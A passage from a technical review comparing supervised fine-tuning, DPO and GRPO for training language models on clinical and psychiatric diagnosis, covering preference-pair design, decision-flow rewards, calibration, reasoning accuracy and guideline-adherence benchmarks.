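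The DPO models also had more training and a second search for the best settings. Savage and colleagues did not run a control that continued SFT for the same time. But they stopped SFT when its validation error levelled off, so more SFT might not have helped. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, SFT scores stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 for one model and between 0.50 and 0.52 for the other, whether training lasted one pass through the data or five.

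The urinary infection task seems closest to applying diagnostic criteria, but it is much simpler. An infection required white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms, and every case in the dataset had the white blood cells, so the model only had to detect whether the passage mentioned symptoms. It learned this through SFT on 300 examples, which is encouraging for a clinic with little data, but DPO could then improve the results very little. The PHQ-9 algorithm combines nine thresholds, a count and a core symptom requirement, so this result does not show that SFT would be enough for it.

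The exam questions provide better evidence for DPO. At least two physicians graded each answer, and the gains of 8 and 7 percentage points amount to about 33 and 29 of the 410 test questions. The rejected answers added information here because they were wrong options that the exam's writers had made plausible.

The gains on summaries are weaker evidence of improvement, because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results, while a weaker model wrote the rejected ones. DPO may have raised the scores only by making the summaries more like GPT-4's.

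### Matched settings and widening margins

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) compared DPO with SFT on the chosen answers alone, in a task about reframing how people explain events in their lives. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same settings. DPO raised the score for coping from 3.51 to 4.21, while SFT raised it to 3.66. DPO also raised the coherence of the answers from 4.73 to 4.82, while SFT lowered it to 4.54.

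A comparison with identical settings can still be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one method can make the other perform worse. In the medical image study, separate searches for the best settings gave SFT a learning rate 20 times DPO's. Developers should therefore tune each method separately.

How much a method appears to improve a model depends on the measure used. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.1 billion parameters on medical exam questions, pairing each right answer with the wrong options. DPO widened the right answer's average lead in log-probability from 0.10 to 0.54, but average accuracy on four exams rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

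DPO can improve the correct diagnosis's margin over a wrong one without changing the model's answer. If a wrong diagnosis leads by 2 points of log-probability and DPO cuts that lead to 1, the model still gives the wrong diagnosis. Widening the lead of a diagnosis that was already first doesn't change the answer either. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. On the exam with long patient descriptions, the model scored 28.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

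DPO also takes more computing than SFT. In the experiments by Savage and colleagues, 1,000 training steps for the urinary infection task took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, they took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. Savage and colleagues report that DPO needed two to three times as much computing as SFT overall in their abstract, but two to four times as much in their results section. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study outside medicine, estimated 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO on one data-centre processor. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four processors, or roughly 15 to 29 times as much processor time as SFT. DPO's extra 22 hours of processor time are minor compared with the hundreds of clinician hours that the data can require.

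### Infertility treatment: accuracy against doctors' judgement

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on 8,201 records from a Chinese hospital. An 8-billion-parameter medical model received a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history. It had to write its reasoning and fill in five fields: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose. They trained the DPO and GRPO versions from the SFT model, and a fourth version was the SFT model with written guidance in its prompt.

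| Version | Average accuracy | Treatment | Regimen | At least one correct diagnosis | All diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.7% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 16.1% |
| SFT with guidance in the prompt | 75.0% | 74.8% | 59.4% | 87.2% | 16.1% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 89.4% | 20.3% |

GRPO has the highest average across infertility type, treatment and regimen, but its lead over SFT is less than half a point, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the difference was significant. GRPO did worse than SFT on regimen, although the paper's text lists regimen among GRPO's best results. A tenth of the records would be about 820 patients, so GRPO's lead on treatment comes from around 22 of them.

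Test data may also have leaked into training. For the second stage of training, Liu and colleagues collected the SFT model's answers on both the training and the test records. If any of those test records remained in the final test, DPO and GRPO had an advantage that SFT did not.

Some of the subgroup results depend on very few patients. For embryo testing for single-gene disorders, GRPO's F1 score rose by 21 points, but the recall figures are consistent with a change from 7 to 10 correct cases out of 16. In the larger standard sperm injection group, GRPO's recall fell, consistent with a drop from 61 to 52 correct cases out of 96.

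Specialists compared SFT with GRPO on 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer. On a five-point scale, they rated SFT higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of the treatment plan (4.21 against 4.09). They found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. They judged that GRPO invented or included irrelevant information less often (15.0% against 18.6%). When picking the best of three answers, they chose SFT in 51.2% of cases, GRPO in 26.2% and the answer based on the original doctor's plan in 22.7%.

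Liu and colleagues blame the GRPO reward, which gave points for four of the fields and none for the reasoning, so training could make the reasoning worse without lowering the reward. Their explanation is plausible, but the differences in ratings are small, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap.

The doctors' choices also cast doubt on the accuracy figures. A model's answer counts as accurate when it matches the hospital's recorded plan, but the specialists preferred that plan less than a quarter of the time. How the plans were presented may explain some of this. Even so, slightly closer agreement with the recorded plans is weak evidence that a model makes better treatment decisions.

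### Why DPO damaged the diagnoses

The specialists did not rate the DPO model, so the main evidence against it is its diagnosis score, which fell by more than half. How Liu and colleagues built the preference pairs probably explains much of the drop. They used the reference answer from the SFT data, which contained the recorded decisions and model-written reasoning, as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the SFT model's own answer for the same patient.

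The 1,678 cases were selected based on the treatment and regimen, and included 300 in which the SFT model had both fields right. The selection did not depend on whether the rejected diagnosis was worse than the chosen one. Since the SFT model named at least one correct diagnosis 87.5% of the time, many rejected answers must have contained a correct diagnosis.

Suppose the reference diagnosis is "tubal factor infertility", and the SFT model writes "infertility due to blocked fallopian tubes" but picks the wrong treatment. DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the correct diagnosis. Fields with a fixed set of labels are safer, because much of the effect cancels when the preferred and rejected answers contain the same label. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on infertility type, which has three labels, fell by only 0.4 points, while accuracy on the free-text diagnoses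 collapsed. This happened after only about 168 updates, which is one pass through 80% of the pairs in batches of eight.

In a related explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that long stretches of shared text diluted the preference signal and the model reverted to oversimplified diagnoses. Likelihood displacement could also have contributed, but they don't report how the probability of the chosen answers changed. They could have protected the diagnosis by copying the SFT model's answer and correcting only the treatment and the reasoning behind it.

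The difference between the two studies therefore reflects the preference pairs more than DPO itself. Every rejected answer was wrong in the exam questions and the message sorting, but many were largely right in the infertility records. The pairs used for plain DPO in the RuleAlign experiments had the same weakness.

### A three-way test on published cases

In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on case reports from medical journals. Their own method is a form of SFT in which the reference answers follow a fixed structure that covers the evidence, the possible diagnoses, the reasons for and against each, and how certain the conclusion is. The model learns this in three stages, from gathering facts to reaching a conclusion. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 897 cases. Language models graded the answers, and both scores run from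 0 to 100.

| Training | Final diagnosis | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt asking for reasoning | 25.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT on diagnoses | 31.7 | 63.7 |
| SFT with ordinary reasoning | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT with structured arguments, one stage | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| SFT with structured arguments, three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| DPO on correct and incorrect reasoning | 32.2 | 71.2 |
| GRPO with rewards for correctness | 32.8 | 73.1 |

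Diagnostic scores differed little between methods, with all six trained versions within three points of each other. Reasoning scores varied more, and much of that variation came from the training text. Replacing ordinary reasoning with structured arguments raised the reasoning score by 10 points with the same algorithm. However, this comparison favours the structured versions because Zhan and colleagues also used the grading system to select the arguments for training.

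Clinicians also rated the reasoning on 50 cases without knowing which model had produced it. They gave the three-stage SFT model 71.0, GRPO 61.0 and SFT with ordinary reasoning 54.5. They did not rate DPO. The language-model graders, by contrast, had scored GRPO level with or slightly above the three-stage model.

In both this study and the infertility study, doctors preferred an SFT model to a GRPO model with similar or better automatic scores. Both GRPO models learned mainly from rewards for correct answers. However, psychiatrists preferred the GRPO-trained intake interviewer to its base model, and its rubric also covered history-taking and communication. The doctors' preference is therefore evidence against rewarding only the answer, but not necessarily against GRPO.

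### Training on decision flows

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that outcome accuracy and procedure adherence can move in opposite directions. Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions from cancer guidelines, each annotated with a decision flow. Their method, GUIDER, rewards the flow as well as the answer, unlike MedGuideX.

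| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| SFT on answers, then GRPO on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| SFT on answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| SFT on answers and flows, then GRPO on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on answers raised accuracy by 26 points but adherence by only 6. Adding the flows to SFT raised adherence by another 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. A developer who measured only accuracy would have picked the model trained on answers alone, which often departs from the guideline.

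Bhatt and Zitnik name two problems that make decision flows hard to train on:

- Path multiplicity: several flows can lead to the same correct decision. A clinician can ask about past mania before counting the symptoms of depression or afterwards, but training on one annotated flow penalises the other order.
- The path–answer gap: a valid flow can end somewhere other than the answer to the question. A flow that ends with "five symptoms present, now ask about mania" is correct but doesn't name a diagnosis.

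A simpler explanation for part of the lost accuracy may be that the flow dominates the SFT loss, as long rationales do. The flow is perhaps a hundred tokens long, and the answer after it is a single letter. Bhatt and Zitnik did not try Shi and colleagues' remedy, a final round of training on the answer alone.

GUIDER's reward works as follows:

1. The model writes four candidate flows for the case. It also continues to learn from the annotated flow by SFT, so that its candidates improve.
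2. Each candidate gets a score s for the share of the annotated flow's steps that it covers.
3. The scores become weights w that add up to 1, with much more weight on the candidates that cover more.
4. With a different prompt and without seeing the candidates, the same model writes its own flow and an answer.
5. A program measures the word overlap J between that flow and each candidate.

The process reward and the total are then:

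process = Σₘ wₘ × sₘ × Jₘ

reward = 1 + 0.2 × process if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose there are only two candidates, one that covers the whole annotated flow and scores 1, and one that covers half of it and scores 0.5. Their weights are 0.92 and 0.08. If the model's flow has an overlap of 0.4 with the first candidate and 0.6 with the second, the process reward is 0.92 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.39. If the answer is right, the total reward is 1.08.

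When all four sampled answers are right, that small bonus alone determines which flows GRPO reinforces, and GRPO's scaling amplifies even slight differences. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the reward, even if one answer followed the guideline until the last step.

The measure of overlap is therefore important, but crude. It divides the number of words that two flows share by the number of distinct words across both, after removing common words and any word or number of one or two characters. "No history of mania" and "history of mania" become identical, as do "5 of 9 symptoms" and "3 of 9 symptoms". "Ask about past mania" and "screen for earlier hypomania" share no words, so they score zero. The measure also ignores the order of the steps because it compares sets of words. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that it can miss equivalent steps worded differently and suggest comparing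 meanings instead. For psychiatric criteria, losing negations and numbers would be more dangerous than missing equivalent steps.

The method also only partly solves path multiplicity. It scores candidates against a single annotated flow, so a valid candidate that takes a different route gets a low score and contributes little. The extra candidates seem to help, since accuracy fell to 77.1 and adherence to 70.2 when the method used one candidate instead of four. But some of that benefit may come from more varied wording rather than more varied valid paths.

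Flows of up to four steps worked best, and allowing eight lowered both scores. Short flows may suit the cancer questions, where the important facts are often a stage of disease and an earlier treatment. Four short steps can't record nine symptoms of depression, their duration and the exclusions, so a psychiatric version would need either longer flows or a separate list of findings.

GPT-5.4 scored adherence by comparing the model's written flow with the annotated one. Because the case description already contained the patient's information, the score measures whether the model explains its decision in the guideline's terms, but not whether it would have asked the right questions. The comparison also lacks a DPO version. Bhatt and Zitnik could have tested whether preference pairs teach adherence as well as their reward does by pairing two correct answers, one with a sound flow and one with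 a flawed flow.

### Reasoning and questions after each kind of training

SFT on labels can remove a model's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models to identify diseases from radiology reports. After SFT, Llama's score for recalling the relevant reasoning fell from between 0.17 and 0.28 to zero on all three datasets. GRPO then raised it to between 0.57 and 0.80. Phi3's reasoning, however, improved with SFT, and on one dataset GRPO improved it no further. A second stage may therefore not be necessary, and developers should check whether SFT left any reasoning for a clinician to read.

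Two experiments on interviews differ in how much reinforcement learning improved results. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) trained three models to request examinations and reach a diagnosis. SFT on cases from hospital discharge notes gave accuracies of 45% to 48%, and reinforcement learning gave 53% to 63%. SFT results levelled off after three of ten passes through the data, so longer training did not close the gap. The models trained with reinforcement learning also took fewer turns. The researchers count this as efficiency, but a shorter psychiatric interview could leave out a question about mania.

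*KlinikeBench* scores required questions separately, which makes its training experiment more relevant to whether models follow a procedure. The team trained Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful interviews by stronger models, then continued with GRPO under two rewards. One scored only the diagnosis, while the other also scored whether the model asked the required questions, carried out the required tests and other actions, and kept to the limits on how it could do so. The table shows results on 50 new cases after 30 steps of GRPO.

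| Training | Correct diagnosis | All required tests and actions | Every requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| SFT | 39% | 33% | 8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on the diagnosis | 44% | 32% | 10% |
| SFT, then GRPO on all requirements | 42% | 32% | 6% |

SFT also raised the share of required questions the model asked, from 39.7% to 77.5%. This is the strongest evidence that imitation can teach a model what to ask when the training examples are complete interviews that meet all the requirements.

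The test was small, so GRPO's further gains could be due to chance. GRPO had limited success in getting the model to ask more of the required questions, even when the reward included them. The training was short, and a longer run might do better. Meeting the requirements didn't guarantee a usable interview. In one case, the GRPO-trained model covered all five required topics and passed every check but later wrote garbled sentences.

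### How much depends on the prompt

A comparison of training methods also needs a good prompted baseline. Prompted models did better than DiagnosticLlama but worse than MedGuideX, so neither prompting nor training is always better. The infertility study's guidance prompt was a weak test because it told the model to use the guidance only if it was unsure. On the cancer questions, GUIDER scored 82.5 for accuracy, against 70.0 for GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger general model. However, Bhatt and Zitnik did not include a version with the relevant guideline in its prompt. On questions based on British guidelines, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9.

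In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompt matters. Eleven language models used recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks to estimate each person's score on the PTSD Checklist, a symptom questionnaire the participants had also completed. Depending on the prompt, the model either estimated scores for four groups of symptoms, which a program added up, or gave a single total. The table shows how closely estimates from Llama 3.1 70B, prompted without worked examples, correlated with the participants' own scores.

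| Added to the prompt | Four groups, added up | Single total | Average error of the single total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.407 | 0.443 | 11.0 points |
| Definitions of the symptom groups | 0.426 | 0.463 | 10.0 points |
| Background on the study | 0.402 | 0.470 | 9.7 points |
| The interview questions | 0.417 | 0.412 | 12.3 points |
| The usual distribution of scores | 0.407 | 0.452 | 7.8 points |

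Without training, the average error varies by more than 4 points. Much of this variation comes from the scale of the estimates, since rescaling them afterwards brought all five errors to between 8.1 and 8.4 points. A fine-tuned model learns the usual range of scores from its training data, so it can appear to understand patients better than a prompted model whose prompt doesn't give that range.

Asking the model for a single total was usually more accurate than adding up separate estimates for each group of questions, although it departs from the structure of the questionnaire. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that errors in the separate estimates accumulate in the sum. The model's estimates for the groups had an average correlation of 0.53 with each other, compared with 0.71 for the participants' own answers. Separate estimates may still be the better choice for a clinic because a clinician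 can check each one.

Reasoning settings also affected the results. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high improved its correlation from 0.388 to 0.422. Telling models to think step by step helped some and hurt others. GUIDER, like MedGuideX, ran with the built-in reasoning mode off, so its untrained baseline may look weaker than it is.

The study included a small supervised model trained to predict checklist scores, but no model trained on preferences. The supervised model reached a correlation of 0.42, close to GPT-5's 0.44 with a standard prompt. Averaging its estimates with GPT-5's gave 0.565, the best result of any combination. The two models seem to make different errors, so a clinic that has already trained a small model could gain more by combining it with a prompted model than by replacing it.

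No method performed best in every comparison. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would follow a supplied text that contradicted what they had memorised. DPO improved their ability to do this most, SFT moderately and GRPO least, which is almost the reverse of the order in the infertility records. The texts were not medical, but a model needs the same skill to apply revised diagnostic criteria from its prompt. Developers could build preference pairs for this skill by changing the required number of symptoms in the prompt from five to six. For a patient with exactly five symptoms, the chosen answer would apply the new threshold and the rejected answer would apply the old one.

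## Reliability in high-stakes assessment

A model that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly may still be too unreliable for a clinic. It should also give the same answer to the same case, report a confidence that matches how often it is right, ask every required question, and work equally well across clinics and patient groups. When it can't determine whether a patient meets the criteria, it should refer the patient to a clinician. Researchers have rarely measured these properties before and after fine-tuning on diagnostic criteria, so developers of psychiatric models often have to infer a training method's effect on reliability from its loss or reward.

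### The same answer to the same case

Language models usually sample their answers, so two runs on the same transcript can produce different diagnoses. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking test-retest reliability, which is agreement between runs with the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Test-retest reliability needs checking even when the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) is set to 0, because rounding in the hardware and unannounced updates to a hosted model can still change the answer.

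*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured test-retest reliability using recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about life in lockdown. Three open models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, estimated each speaker's anxiety and depression on a scale from 0 to 21, three times per transcript. For Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, the intraclass correlation between runs was at least 0.89. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on transcripts typed by people, but fell to 0.36 and 0.38 on automatic transcripts with about 10% of the words wrong.

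Consistent scores can still be wrong. Gemma was the most consistent of the three models, but its estimates correlated at only 0.38 to 0.48 with the speakers' own questionnaire scores. The models also cited different evidence for similar scores. Two models' scores correlated at up to 0.87, while the keywords they cited overlapped by 7% to 25%.

Fine-tuning probably makes answers more repeatable, although this is an inference from how the methods work. SFT on consistent reference answers concentrates probability on one verdict, and DPO and GRPO tend to concentrate it further. If the verdict is wrong, the model will repeat the error more consistently. A program can do the counting for a rule like the PHQ-9 algorithm, so that only the model's symptom scores can vary.

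Test results vary between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, and ran the test three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. A developer who tested a model once before and once after fine-tuning could easily mistake a change of this size for an improvement.

### Confidence that matches the error rate

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

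calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model makes 100 assessments with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven non-medical tasks, such as reading comprehension and school mathematics, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its answers. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table's last column gives the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

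| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell with both GRPO and DPO, although the abstract states that they "degraded confidence reliability". Only DPO made the model worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. SFT corrected much of the model's overconfidence, but further reinforcement learning and DPO did not. The experiment can't show how much calibration a model loses in preference training, because Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before the test began.

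The difference arises because the SFT loss pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, whereas the GRPO and DPO losses keep raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the alternatives, often until the model gives it a probability close to 1.

Calibration matters to a clinic because it makes a confidence threshold for referral usable. Xie and colleagues tested a similar decision, in which the model looked up information only when its confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of cases in which the original model looked up information rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%. A clinic that wanted to refer the half of its patients about whom the model was least confident could find a suitable threshold with the SFT model, but with the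 original model even a threshold of 0.9 would refer fewer than a third.

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. Another option is to have the model state a confidence c during reinforcement learning and subtract (c − y)² from the reward, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is smallest when c equals the true chance of being right. No study covered here tests either approach on psychiatric diagnosis, and both calibrate the model only to its reference labels. If clinicians in the training data diagnosed depression too readily, a well-calibrated model will be confident in the same mistakes.

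### Better answers, worse reasoning

A clinician who can't rely on a model's confidence may check its reasoning instead. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that SFT can make the reasoning less accurate while the answers improve. They had a large DeepSeek model write out its reasoning on medical exam questions and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate it. Kimi-K2.6 then judged the factual accuracy of each step separately, with the question and answer key in view and instructions to ignore style.

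| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (majority of 64 answers) | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Same, where both final answers were right | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Errors in steps that raise or weigh a diagnosis | 31.1% | 61.8% |

The exact percentages depend on the judge, and two other judges had a kappa of only 0.43 with each other. Errors increased with every judge and prompt, by 8 to 20 percentage points. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors in the fine-tuned model's steps (40.7%) than in the original model's (27.4%). The expert found errors in 2.4% of the DeepSeek model's steps.

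Jiang and colleagues explain the split by looking at the questions that fine-tuning corrected. The original model had already ranked the right option second on 123 of these 159 questions, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the answer. Writing sound reasoning takes much more knowledge, and the fine-tuned model had learned to write like an expert without always having the facts. Its use of cautious words hardly changed, so its wording would not warn a reader that the reasoning might be wrong.

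The effect was smaller in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, improved in both its answers and its reasoning steps. Errors also did not increase on school science questions, where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer. This suggests that a rationale for the PHQ-9 algorithm, with nine findings and a count, is less at risk than an open-ended discussion of possible diagnoses, but nobody has tested that.

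The most useful result for developers is that more than a third of the steps in the fine-tuned model's correct answers contained errors. A common way to save clinicians' time when creating training data is to have a model write rationales and keep those that end in the right diagnosis, but this filter would let many of these errors through. A reward for the final answer would also miss them. The doctors who preferred SFT models to GRPO models were comparing two trained models, so their preference does not contradict this audit.

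### Keeping to the guideline

Omitted questions are the hardest failure to detect from a diagnosis. The interviewer model trained by reinforcement learning still omitted critical questions in most simulated intakes. Two large benchmarks from 2026 measure whether models follow clinical guidelines, but neither focuses on psychiatry.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built MEGA-CDP from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. A language model turned each guideline into a decision tree and wrote a case for each path through it, 42,353 in all. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases in two versions of the test, both with the guideline in the prompt. In the first, the model received the whole case and wrote out its decision flow. In the second, it had to question a simulated patient, and its questions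 counted as the flow.

To measure adherence, a judge model scores how well each of the model's steps matches each reference step, from 0 to 1. A program then finds the cheapest way to line up the two sequences without changing their order:

pathway cost = (1/K) Σₖ (1 − cₖ)

K is the number of matched pairs and cₖ is the score of pair k. A cost of 0 means the two flows match completely.

Suppose the reference has four steps: check core symptoms, count symptoms, ask about mania and ask about medication. A model that skips the mania question but otherwise matches the reference gets one step in four wrong, for a penalty of 25%. A model that completes all four steps but swaps the middle two gets a penalty of at least 40%. The measure therefore penalises a harmless change of order more than a dangerous omission, so a clinic that used it would need to count missed exclusions separately.

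| Model | Cost, full case | Accuracy, full case | Cost, interview | Accuracy, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 42.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 35.1% |

Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but two patterns are informative. Accuracy fell by an average of 41 points when models had to gather the evidence themselves. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model on full cases, but it followed the guideline less closely than GPT-5.4, which was 13 points less accurate.

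Baichuan-M3 is a version of Qwen3-235B with further training in clinical interviewing and decisions. In interviews, it reached the right decision more often than Qwen3-235B, but it followed the supplied guideline less closely in both versions of the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training was poorly matched to a task that requires following a supplied guideline. If so, fine-tuning a model on one clinic's protocol could make it worse at following another's.

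Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested whether models apply guidelines they haven't been shown. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and, for each one, had a model write a conversation in which a doctor applies it. To test recognition, they gave the tested model the whole conversation and asked it to identify the recommendation. To test adherence, they stopped the conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation and asked the tested model to write the next reply.

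The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations. GPT-5 had the highest adherence, at 63.2%, which is below the lowest recognition rate. On the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm or death within days, recognition was higher but adherence was lower for every model, and GPT-5's adherence was 61.3%. Some of the gap may come from the test, since a doctor could reasonably ask another question before giving the recommendation. Even so, the models clearly do not always apply the guidelines they know at the right moment.

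Neither benchmark compares training methods. In *KlinikeBench*, SFT on complete interviews nearly doubled the share of required questions that the model asked, and preference pairs or rewards can target an omission directly. But all three methods only make the model more likely to ask a required question. A checklist enforced by a program, like the one recommended for the intake interviewer, can guarantee that the item on mania isn't left blank, although someone still has to check that the model asked about it properly.

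### When the criteria can't be settled

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the evidence fits two disorders. *MentalBench* tests whether models can recognize this, using pairs of similar disorders from the DSM-5. The models could choose one or more of four options. Only one diagnosis is correct when the case includes a fact that separates the two disorders, but in ambiguous cases that fact is missing and the correct answer is to name both.

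| Model | Ambiguous cases | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.4% | 2.5% |

The proprietary models usually gave one diagnosis even when the evidence supported two. The open models often gave both even when an exclusion ruled one out, so their better scores on ambiguous cases may mostly reflect a tendency to name two disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 62.7%. All the models did well on the clear cases when the prompt told them to choose exactly one answer, which suggests that they had learned the criteria but not how to judge when the evidence was sufficient.

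Training could make this worse if every reference answer ends in a diagnosis, because SFT then teaches the model to always give one. The training set should include the same case with and without the deciding fact, as in the preference pairs about mania.

A computed reward needs a score for referral. If a right diagnosis earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing always pays. Suppose instead that a wrong diagnosis loses k points and a referral earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then gains from diagnosing only if:

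p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct diagnosis, loses k points for a wrong one, and scores zero for abstaining. With k at 3, diagnosing raises its expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 75%. The clinic can choose k for each disorder according to how much harm an error would do. The threshold follows from the arithmetic, but searches have found no study that has tried this approach in psychiatric diagnosis.

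Prompting alone can improve decisions about when to withhold a diagnosis. In October 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues reported on PsyCIDRA, in which one agent interviews the person and another writes a report from the transcript. Neither agent is fine-tuned. The interviewer keeps notes and can consult expert-written advice. Both agents can look up the criteria in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The report must list supporting, conflicting and missing evidence before naming any disorder.

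In interviews with adult volunteers in Iran, PsyCIDRA agreed with two psychologists on whether to propose a diagnosis in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for a simpler prompt. The two systems interviewed different people, about 50 each, so the difference could be due to chance. A better comparison ran both diagnosing agents on all 101 transcripts. The psychologists had proposed no diagnosis for 58 of these people. PsyCIDRA's agent also proposed none for 39 of the 58, but it proposed a disorder for the other 19. The simpler agent proposed none for 27 of the 58.

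In the interviews, PsyCIDRA scored slightly lower than the simpler prompt on diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), and reviewers raised concerns about how it handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews. The psychologists worked only from the transcripts, so they and the agent could agree on a diagnosis even when the interview included no questions about mania.

### Other clinics and other patients

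A model can also fail on patients who speak differently from those in its training or test data. Phi-4 often cited "erm" as evidence of anxiety in the Scottish recordings. The speakers had a median age of 62, and in older people such hesitations may have little to do with anxiety. Automatic transcription removed many of the hesitations, and the correlation between Phi-4's estimates and the speakers' own anxiety scores rose from 0.47 to 0.50. The change is small, but it shows how a model can treat a feature of one age group's speech as a symptom.

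In *MentalBench*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters scored 10.6 points lower on average when a case was described in the patient's own words instead of a clinical summary, while larger models scored 3.7 points lower. Clinics usually fine-tune small models, so a model trained on doctors' notes may do much worse in a conversation.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) compared published medical models on differences between demographic groups. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which has extra training in medical reasoning, had a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for Med42-8B. But it was 11 points less accurate, and a model that does worse for everyone can have a smaller gap. Developers should report accuracy for each group as well as the difference.

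Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model one hospital's diagnostic habits along with the criteria, and preference training can teach it the tastes of one group of raters. A programmed rule applies the same threshold everywhere, but the model still has to recognise the symptom in each patient's words. The obvious test is to leave whole clinics out of the training data and measure the model's performance on their patients.

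### How far to trust a model judge

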